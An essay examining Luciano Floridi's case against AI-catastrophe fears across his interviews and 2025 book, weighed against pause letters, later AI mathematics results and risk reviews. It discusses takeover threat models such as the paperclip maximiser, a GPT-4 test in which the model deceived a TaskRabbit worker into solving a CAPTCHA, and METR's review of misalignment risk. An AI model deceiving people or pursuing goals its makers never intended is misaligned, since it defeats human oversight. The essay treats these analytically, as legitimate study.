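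Bostrom illustrates this with a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. Fortune (2023) retold the thought experiment that July, when P(doom), the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, had become a common topic. The machine turns everything it can reach into paper clips, including us, without hating anyone. The result would be the same whether it understood perfectly well that its makers never wanted this or understood nothing. The chess program in the burning building is a small version of Bostrom's worry, since it too keeps pursuing its objective and ignores everything its designers left out.

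Floridi reasons in the same way about his own car. He had just bought one that steers itself, and he told the interviewers that he watches it constantly: "I don't believe there is any intelligence, so this thing is dangerous." One car can do only limited damage, but that is because it controls so little.

His argument does work against the fear of an AI that would dominate us and "make us slaves", as he describes it. If a system has no purposes of its own, it has no ambition to rule. But people who had studied LLMs were less sure that they lack anything like purposes. When Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, who had led an early study of GPT-4, whether the model had developed internal goals and was using them to choose its outputs, Bubeck answered, "We have no idea."

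Floridi also rejects the argument that because nature has made a brain, we must be able to build one. Nature made the solar system too, he says, and nobody expects engineers to make another. But the solar system is too big to build, whereas a human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms. A machine also doesn't need to copy a brain to outperform people at most tasks, just as his dishwasher doesn't need to copy his hands to wash dishes.

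Floridi has a much better answer in his account of why mindless agents succeed, which is that people have adapted the environment to them. In a takeover, the environment would suit them very badly. People would resist, change passwords and cut cables, and the system would keep meeting situations that nobody had arranged for it. An agent that depends on white lines in the road would not get far once its opponents began to paint over them. Unlike a definition of intelligence, this account gives a reason to expect such systems to fail at a takeover.

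This reassurance is weaker the more of the world people have already adapted to AI. Banks, hospitals and electricity grids run on software, so an agent could do immense harm without leaving an environment that suits it. Floridi expects the adapted part to grow, and warns that people may end up marginalised in it. As it grows, cutting the cables would do more harm to everyone who depends on them. His answer is also a factual claim that could prove false, and LLMs already give some reason to doubt it, because they learnt from text that people had written for one another.

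AI could also cause a catastrophe without taking over. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the pause letter cites, has argued that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate" existing risks such as climate change, as quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gives an example from 2022, when researchers showed that a model for designing medicines could design new biochemical weapons instead. No one would say that model understands anything. Floridi accepts dangers of this sort, and told the Brazilian philosophers that AI could be "a tool for evil in the wrong hands". His argument that AI lacks intelligence therefore does not rule out misuse, however large the harm.

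### Experiments, error margins and dates

Floridi complains that warnings about AI have "become completely detached from real science". He says they come without experiments or margins of error and always amount to "it could happen one day". He compares this to worrying about zombies.

This is a fair criticism of the extinction statement. The day after the statement appeared, Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, asked in *AI May Be an 'Extinction Risk,' But How?* (2023) for more specific detail about how extinction could happen. The statement's wording was loose enough for people who disagreed about extinction to sign it. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed although he does not think that AI could make humanity extinct. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he had read the statement as ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk "worth taking seriously, but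 not something to panic over".

The pause letter cites more support. Its first footnote alone lists a dozen works, though several are books and most contain arguments for the danger rather than measurements of it. In its answers to questions, the institute mentions a test that OpenAI described in its system card, a safety report on GPT-4. The test showed that people could prompt the model into tricking a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Results like this show that particular harmful abilities exist, but they don't give a probability of extinction, and it's hard to see how any experiment could.

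Floridi asks for less evidence when he discusses other technologies. In an interview on 19 October 2023, which Cantarini published as *Entrevista com Prof. Luciano Floridi, por Paola Cantarini*, he argued against innovating first and regulating later. His example was the Zeppelin, the hydrogen airship that seemed to have a great future until it caught fire with people on board. He said that regulators could have stepped in much earlier, and that people reconsidered nuclear weapons only after two cities had been bombed. He could reply that everyone knew hydrogen burns, whereas nobody knows that a superintelligence can exist. That difference is real, but the question is still how likely superintelligence is, and Floridi offers no error margin for his view that it will not come.

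### Who gains from the alarm

Floridi says the earlier Singularitarians were believers, but the people who now spread the fear of superintelligence "have a vested interest" because they make money from AI or run big research labs. He gives the example of Musk, who signed the pause letter and within days began buying the technology for his own AI company. Floridi thinks "anyone in his right mind" would stop if he really believed in the danger.

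Press reports from the time make Musk's conduct look even worse. On 30 March, the Italian news site L'Indipendente (2023) reported that he had already started a project to build a rival AI, and that the pause would in practice bind only Google and OpenAI. PC Gamer reported that his foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million. But he had been making the same warnings since 2014, before he had any AI lab to promote.

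Someone can also sign the letter and keep building AI without being a hypocrite. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed it, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely partly because the companies don't trust one another to stop. A company director who fears AI may still think that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone worse. That belief is convenient for the director, but it can still be sincere.

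Floridi's suspicion fits the extinction statement better, because the lab leaders who signed it committed themselves to nothing. *L'ipocrisia del «rischio di estinzione» denunciato dai boss dell'intelligenza artificiale*, published in L'Indipendente on 1 June 2023, accused them of hypocrisy. But Geoffrey Hinton also signed, and he had just left Google. Fortune reported that he had held back from criticising any company while he worked there.

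Some of the loudest warnings of 2026 are difficult to read as advertising. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Bengio, who has no frontier AI company to promote, urged safety-minded staff to quit such companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). Floridi's list of rewards does include visibility and fame, which a resignation can bring. But critics of the warnings also gain visibility, so that part of the charge applies equally to both sides.

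Company leaders who warn about AI are still suspected of self-interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In 2023 Floridi had suspected the opposite, that alarm served to keep legislation away. Either suspicion may be right about a particular company. But because self-interest can explain both asking for laws and avoiding them, it is weak evidence about whether the danger is real. At most, Floridi has shown that nobody should believe in the danger merely because the head of a lab warns of it.

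### Clean water and other present harms

Floridi put the number of people without clean water at 800 million and said, "Now that is an existential risk." By comparison, he said, AI taking over the world is "science fiction, a distraction, and is not funny anymore". He had made a similar point about water in his 2022 paper, and he still gave no reason to think that people who stopped worrying about superintelligence would do anything about the lack of clean water.

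The distraction he described to HuffPost in April is more plausible, because the same few legislators and journalists deal with every kind of AI harm. He feared that the letter would draw their attention away from disinformation, criminal misuse, environmental damage and the power of the companies that make AI. Others who studied AI shared the worry. PC Gamer quotes Dori-Hacohen's complaint that important lesser risks don't get "the same kind of Hollywood-level attention". Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

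Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) lists the philosopher Seth Lazar, the first of those three, among the pause letter's signatories. He evidently saw no contradiction between asking for a pause and objecting to talk of extinction. The Future of Life Institute likewise answered that present and future dangers are "not mutually exclusive". Some of its proposals, such as labelling AI-made content and making companies liable for harm, would help with both.

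Floridi feared that the letter would delay legislation, by which he meant the European Union's AI Act. He considered the Act imperfect but a step in the right direction. This fear is one of the few parts of his argument that could be checked against later events. The EU adopted the Act in 2024.

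## What he has said since, and whether his position hardened

In 2025 Floridi revised several of his papers into a book, *La differenza fondamentale* ("The Fundamental Difference"), which won the international non-fiction award of Italy's Premio Strega. The difference is between acting and understanding. The Spanish edition is titled *Esto no es inteligencia* ("This Is Not Intelligence") (Floridi, 2026). In the first part of the book, Floridi develops the thesis of his 2023 editorial under the name "artificial agency", and in the second he considers what this agency is doing to work, transport, creativity and politics.

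### The bubble and the astrologers

Floridi argues that the excitement about AI looks like a financial bubble. He compares it with five earlier ones, including the dot-com and cryptocurrency booms. Each involved a technology that might change things, speculation that ran ahead of it, new ways of justifying high valuations, many small investors and too little regulation. He thinks this bubble and science fiction form a vicious circle that leads people to see AI as an intelligence that could become an ultraintelligence and threaten an apocalypse. The circle persists, he says, because people talk about machines as if they were minds, while cognitive scientists and neuroscientists talk about minds as if they were computers.

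He may well be right about the bubble, but a bubble shows only that investors have paid too much. The dot-com boom ended in a crash, but the internet still changed the world, and Floridi accepts that AI has the same kind of potential. The vicious circle would explain why people might believe in superintelligence even if it never came to exist, but it is no reason to think that superintelligence won't exist.

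In the preface, Floridi warns readers that he will not speculate about hypothetical scenarios, and he gladly leaves that to futurologists, "our new astrologers". But he is willing to think ahead about some dangers. He also promises in the preface to consider what could happen, and in the first chapter he insists that we anticipate the social effects of AI now, because correcting them later would cost far too much.

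He does discuss serious dangers. He worries about "hyperpersuasion", in which AI systems learn what persuades each person and quietly steer what people buy, believe and vote for. He expects hackers to use AI to exploit software flaws automatically and on a large scale, and to break encryption. He also writes that AI in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza has cut the time for human decisions to seconds. None of this requires intelligence in his sense, yet an AI would need the same abilities to take over.

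Floridi answers that humans always make the decisions that really matter in the end. A few pages later, when he discusses who is liable for harm, he writes that the decision-maker may be an AI system operating autonomously, with no human supervising it. He raises this as a legal problem, but it also counts against his claim that humans always make the important decisions.

He also thinks artificial agency can develop a long way. He writes that its limit is "the sky of our intelligence", which seems to mean that people can take it as far as their own intelligence allows.

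### The conjecture about certainty and scope

The first part of the book ends with the claim that generative AI is inherently fallible. Floridi had put this forward in June 2025 in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*. He conjectures that no system can maximise both certainty, meaning absolute, provable correctness, and scope, meaning the ability to handle the open-ended complexity of the real world. For example, engineers can prove that a program that only adds whole numbers always gives the right answer, but nobody can prove that a chatbot, which will attempt almost anything, will get its next answer right.

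Immediato (2025), in a critique of the paper, gives the formal version as

1 − *C(M)* · *S(M)* ≥ *k*

where *C(M)* is the certainty of a system *M*, *S(M)* is its scope and *k* is a constant. This is the same as *C(M)* · *S(M)* ≤ 1 − *k*. Suppose, for illustration, that both quantities run from 0 to 1 and that *k* is 0.1. Their product can then be at most 0.9, so a system with the full scope of 1 can have a certainty of at most 0.9, and the other way round. It matters that the multiplication comes first. With brackets around 1 − *C(M)*, the formula would let certainty rise as scope grew, which is the opposite of a trade-off.

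Floridi supports the conjecture with three parallels. The more a formal logic can express, the harder it is to reason in it. The "No Free Lunch" theorems show that no learning algorithm is best at every problem, and engineers have found that complex AI systems are hard to verify formally in full. These parallels make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it, and Floridi leaves it for others to prove or refute.

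Immediato objects that nobody can compute the conjecture or apply it in practice. Floridi links scope to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data, and no algorithm can work out that length in every case. This is a good objection to using the formula as a guide for engineers, which Floridi hopes a refined version will become, but it doesn't show that the conjecture is false.

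Even if the conjecture is true, it limits what people can prove about a system, not how well the system performs. A doctor with wide experience is fallible too, and may still be right far more often than anyone else. The conjecture is also awkward for Floridi if he wants to calm people down. Bostrom and Russell worry that nobody knows how to guarantee that a very capable system will do what its makers intended. If Floridi is right, such a guarantee may be impossible for any system with a wide enough scope.

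### The interviews of 2026

Floridi gave several interviews in the second half of 2026. He told Fontevecchia (2026), of the Argentine newspaper Perfil, that we should not try to slow AI down, but should adopt it "in an intelligent and critical way". The most detailed interview is *Luciano Floridi*, which ISSNAF, a foundation for Italian scholars in North America, published on 10 September. In it, he says that two stories dominate the public debate. In one, enthusiasts promise a cure for everything, and in the other, catastrophists announce an existential risk. He says the two sides seem to be opponents but "work as allies", because both take AI to be an intelligence on its way to surpassing us.

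Floridi says he argued this in a newspaper column in February 2020 and has not changed his mind since, and he adds "a loud 'I told you so'". He thinks people who predicted the imminent end of work owe everyone an apology, as do those who promised a panacea. His example is Amazon, which cut about 30,000 corporate jobs and at first gave AI as the main reason. The company later said AI was not the reason for the vast majority of the cuts, and Reuters reported that Amazon was reducing overheads and correcting for over-hiring in the pandemic. Floridi expects AI to change the kind of work people do more than the amount.

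"Predictions that carry dates can be checked," he adds. That is fair, but his own record of predictions is mixed. In 2022 he wrote that AI would go on failing the Turing test for any realistically foreseeable future. In the book he accepts that readers may already be unable to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. A Turing test is harder than that, since the judge can ask questions, but his forecast looked weak within a year. Besides, most people who warn about superintelligence have not said that it would arrive by 2026, so its absence so far doesn't show that he was right and they were wrong.

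Floridi also recalls his time on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group, whose guidelines shaped the ethics of the EU's AI Act. He says the group spent its time on bias, accountability and data governance, and "nobody needed a rogue superintelligence to fill the agenda". But the group published those guidelines in 2019, when the best language models could barely keep a story going for a page, so its agenda is not much of a guide to what such a group should discuss now.

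In New York in November, he said that big tech companies had "sold too many promises", according to Italpress' *Intelligenza artificiale, Floridi a New York* (2026). The same day, he said we should have a "good fear" of AI because it is an extremely powerful tool. Italpress' *IA, Floridi "Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa"* (2026) lists the fears he considers real: who controls what, data, and environmental impact.

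He was harsher in an interview with the journalist Patricia Fernández de Lis, which a Brazilian institute republished in Portuguese on 3 December as *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* (Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, 2026). He told her that the theory of an AI apocalypse is the sum of "disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed", though he still called the change AI brings "surprising".

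### What changed between 2015 and 2026

| | 2015–16 | 2023 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is true AI possible? | Logically yes, but it is "utterly implausible" | "Artificial intelligence" is a contradiction in terms, and nothing of the kind is coming | AI is a form of agency and not of intelligence |
| How capable are present systems? | Often better than people at single tasks, but no progress on the Turing test | Extraordinary with text, but weak at simple inference and arithmetic | They translate, diagnose, check legal documents and "do advanced maths", but generative AI will always be fallible |
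| Why do people warn? | They believe in the singularity as others believe in a religion | Some are naive, and others want money, power or fame | Disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed |
| Which dangers are real? | What people do with technology, for example to privacy, politics and war | Manipulation, disinformation, the loss of autonomy, environmental damage | Who controls AI and data, hyperpersuasion, bias, cyberattacks, war, environmental damage |
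| What should we do? | Forget superintelligence and deal with the problems that people cause | Regulate and innovate in step, without a pause | Adopt AI critically, don't slow it down, and hold people responsible for it |

As Floridi says, his position on superintelligence has hardly changed. He has, however, come to think better of the machines and worse of the people who fear them. By the end of 2026 he was attributing the whole theory partly to greed.

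The "good fear" is a small concession, though it seems larger next to the headline of Floridi's 2016 Financial Times article, which was that humans had nothing to fear from intelligent machines. He had already written in that article that plenty of machines "can do amazing things, often better than humans". In 2026 he fears AI as a tool in the hands of whoever controls it, and he was already warning about the power of AI companies in 2023.

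The first row of the table might suggest a bigger change. Until 2022 Floridi held that true AI was logically possible, which separated him from the AItheists. Then in 2023 he told the three Brazilian philosophers that artificial intelligence is like "a happily married bachelor". If he meant this literally, he had come to agree with the AItheists that true AI is logically impossible.

Floridi probably didn't mean that genuinely intelligent AI is a contradiction in terms, like a married bachelor. In the same conversation he said that if that kind of AI were ever developed, it would be a big problem, which would be an odd thing to say about something logically impossible. His comparison with the solar system likewise implies that building a brain is beyond us, not that it is contradictory. He made the bachelor remark in answer to a question about vocabulary and went straight on to horsepower,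 so his point seems to be that we normally use the word "intelligent" for living things. As an argument about what engineers can build, it would be very weak, because the same reasoning would prove that nobody will ever build an artificial heart, simply by reserving the word "heart" for the ones that grow.

### The accelerator and the steering wheel

Floridi gave his fullest account of what he wants governments to do in his October 2023 interview with Cantarini. He wants innovation and regulation to alternate like the steps of a person walking, and rejects the idea that innovation should come first and regulation afterwards. He also compares innovation to a car's accelerator and regulation to its steering wheel. Regulation sets the direction, and if the direction is good, he thinks the car should go as fast as possible.

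This explains how he can want strict laws and still oppose both the pause letter and, three years later, any attempt to slow AI down. But his car analogy leaves out the brake, and his own example of the Zeppelin needs one, because better steering would not have made hydrogen safe. Slowing down is also useful when it isn't yet clear where AI is heading.

Floridi would welcome worldwide rules on AI and thinks we have a moral duty to work towards them, but he thinks the chance of success is very slim, since countries haven't even agreed on the shape of an electric plug. Without worldwide rules, a company can move to wherever the rules are loosest, which makes it harder to rely on steering alone.

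Floridi told Cantarini that the people behind the pause letter were naive at best and manipulative at worst. He also said that OpenAI had promoted the letter, but this is wrong, since Altman had not signed it and had criticised it. Floridi thought two real dangers had become newly pressing. He said that recommendation systems erode people's autonomy by nudging every choice, from a film on Netflix to a political party, and that AI-made texts and pictures make people wonder what is still special about themselves.

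By 2026 he was putting more weight on responsibility. He told ISSNAF that a system that understands nothing can't answer for what it does, so the people who designed, bought and deployed it must. As he put it, "The task can be delegated. The responsibility cannot." This is sensible, and anyone who fears superintelligence could agree with it. But making people answer for a disaster helps prevent it only if they can foresee what their system will do and can still stop it.

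### From simple sums to the local smoothing conjecture

In his March 2023 editorial, Floridi listed simple arithmetic and trivial inferences among the things LLMs get wrong. By October 2026, LLMs were doing research mathematics. That month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). The result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, which human mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only in 2025.

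That proof was one of many such results. Earlier the same month, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026).

Another result concerns one of the dangers in Floridi's book, the use of AI to break encryption and similar protections. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist forgery even by quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the attack effectively halved the strength of its keys. The model took 60 hours to find it, at a usage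 cost of about $100,000.

Floridi's evidence of AI's incompetence is therefore out of date, and he has dropped it. He told ISSNAF that AI systems now "do advanced maths" and draft holiday budgets "without understanding anything whatsoever". He said his phone plays chess far better than he does but understands no more than his grandmother's coffee pot. No theorem that an AI proves can refute this, because he has never accepted output as evidence of understanding. He could even say that mathematics suits his account especially well, because it has exact rules and answers that computers can check, so it is an environment that people have already made fit for machines.

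The sign error also fits his conjecture about certainty and scope, as does the way OpenAI guarded against errors in the local smoothing proof. Within a day, it had the proof translated into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This combined a general model, which has wide scope but can make mistakes, with a reliable checker that can do only one thing, and the result was both new and certain. The combination works only where people can state the problem exactly, so it doesn't refute the conjecture, but the conjecture is less of an obstacle than it sounds.

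The new results do make it much harder to get from "no understanding" to "no danger". If Floridi is right that the models understand nothing, then they proved what specialists had failed to prove for 35 years without any understanding, and nobody can rely on the lack of it to stop them elsewhere. If a proof like this does require understanding, then the models have some and he is wrong about them, which gives him no reason for calm either.

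### Low risk, for now

Some AI evaluators agree with Floridi that the danger is currently low. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which its models pursue goals their makers did not intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or training. But METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

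METR's reassurance holds only while models have limited capabilities. Each stronger model could raise the risk, so people have to keep checking. Floridi's reassurance depends on AI lacking intelligence, and he sees no more intelligence in a system that proves theorems than in one that gets sums wrong. He would presumably say the same about a model ten times as capable, so nobody can use his argument to judge when to start worrying.

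The review does partly support his old complaint that warnings about AI come without experiments or margins of error. METR had a best guess, but admitted that its methods might miss what it was looking for. But that uncertainty also counts against anyone who is sure there is nothing to find.

### The ten-year test

In 2023 Floridi told the Brazilian philosophers that he would be "very happy" to hear in ten years that he had been completely wrong, and imagined someone looking back at their conversation and saying, "look how silly that professor was". He hoped he was right that we are "not creating a new form of intelligence".

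By 2033 it may be obvious whether an AI has done anything like what the Singularitarians fear. If none has, Floridi will have been right so far, although even a likely disaster might not have happened by then. It will be as hard as it is today to settle whether we have created a new form of intelligence, unless he says what would change his mind.

His prediction that people will stop taking the words "artificial intelligence" literally is easier to test, and in the book he expects it to come true soon. In December 2026, Instituto Humanitas Unisinos still introduced him as a man who had spent years urging everyone to stop calling the technology intelligence.
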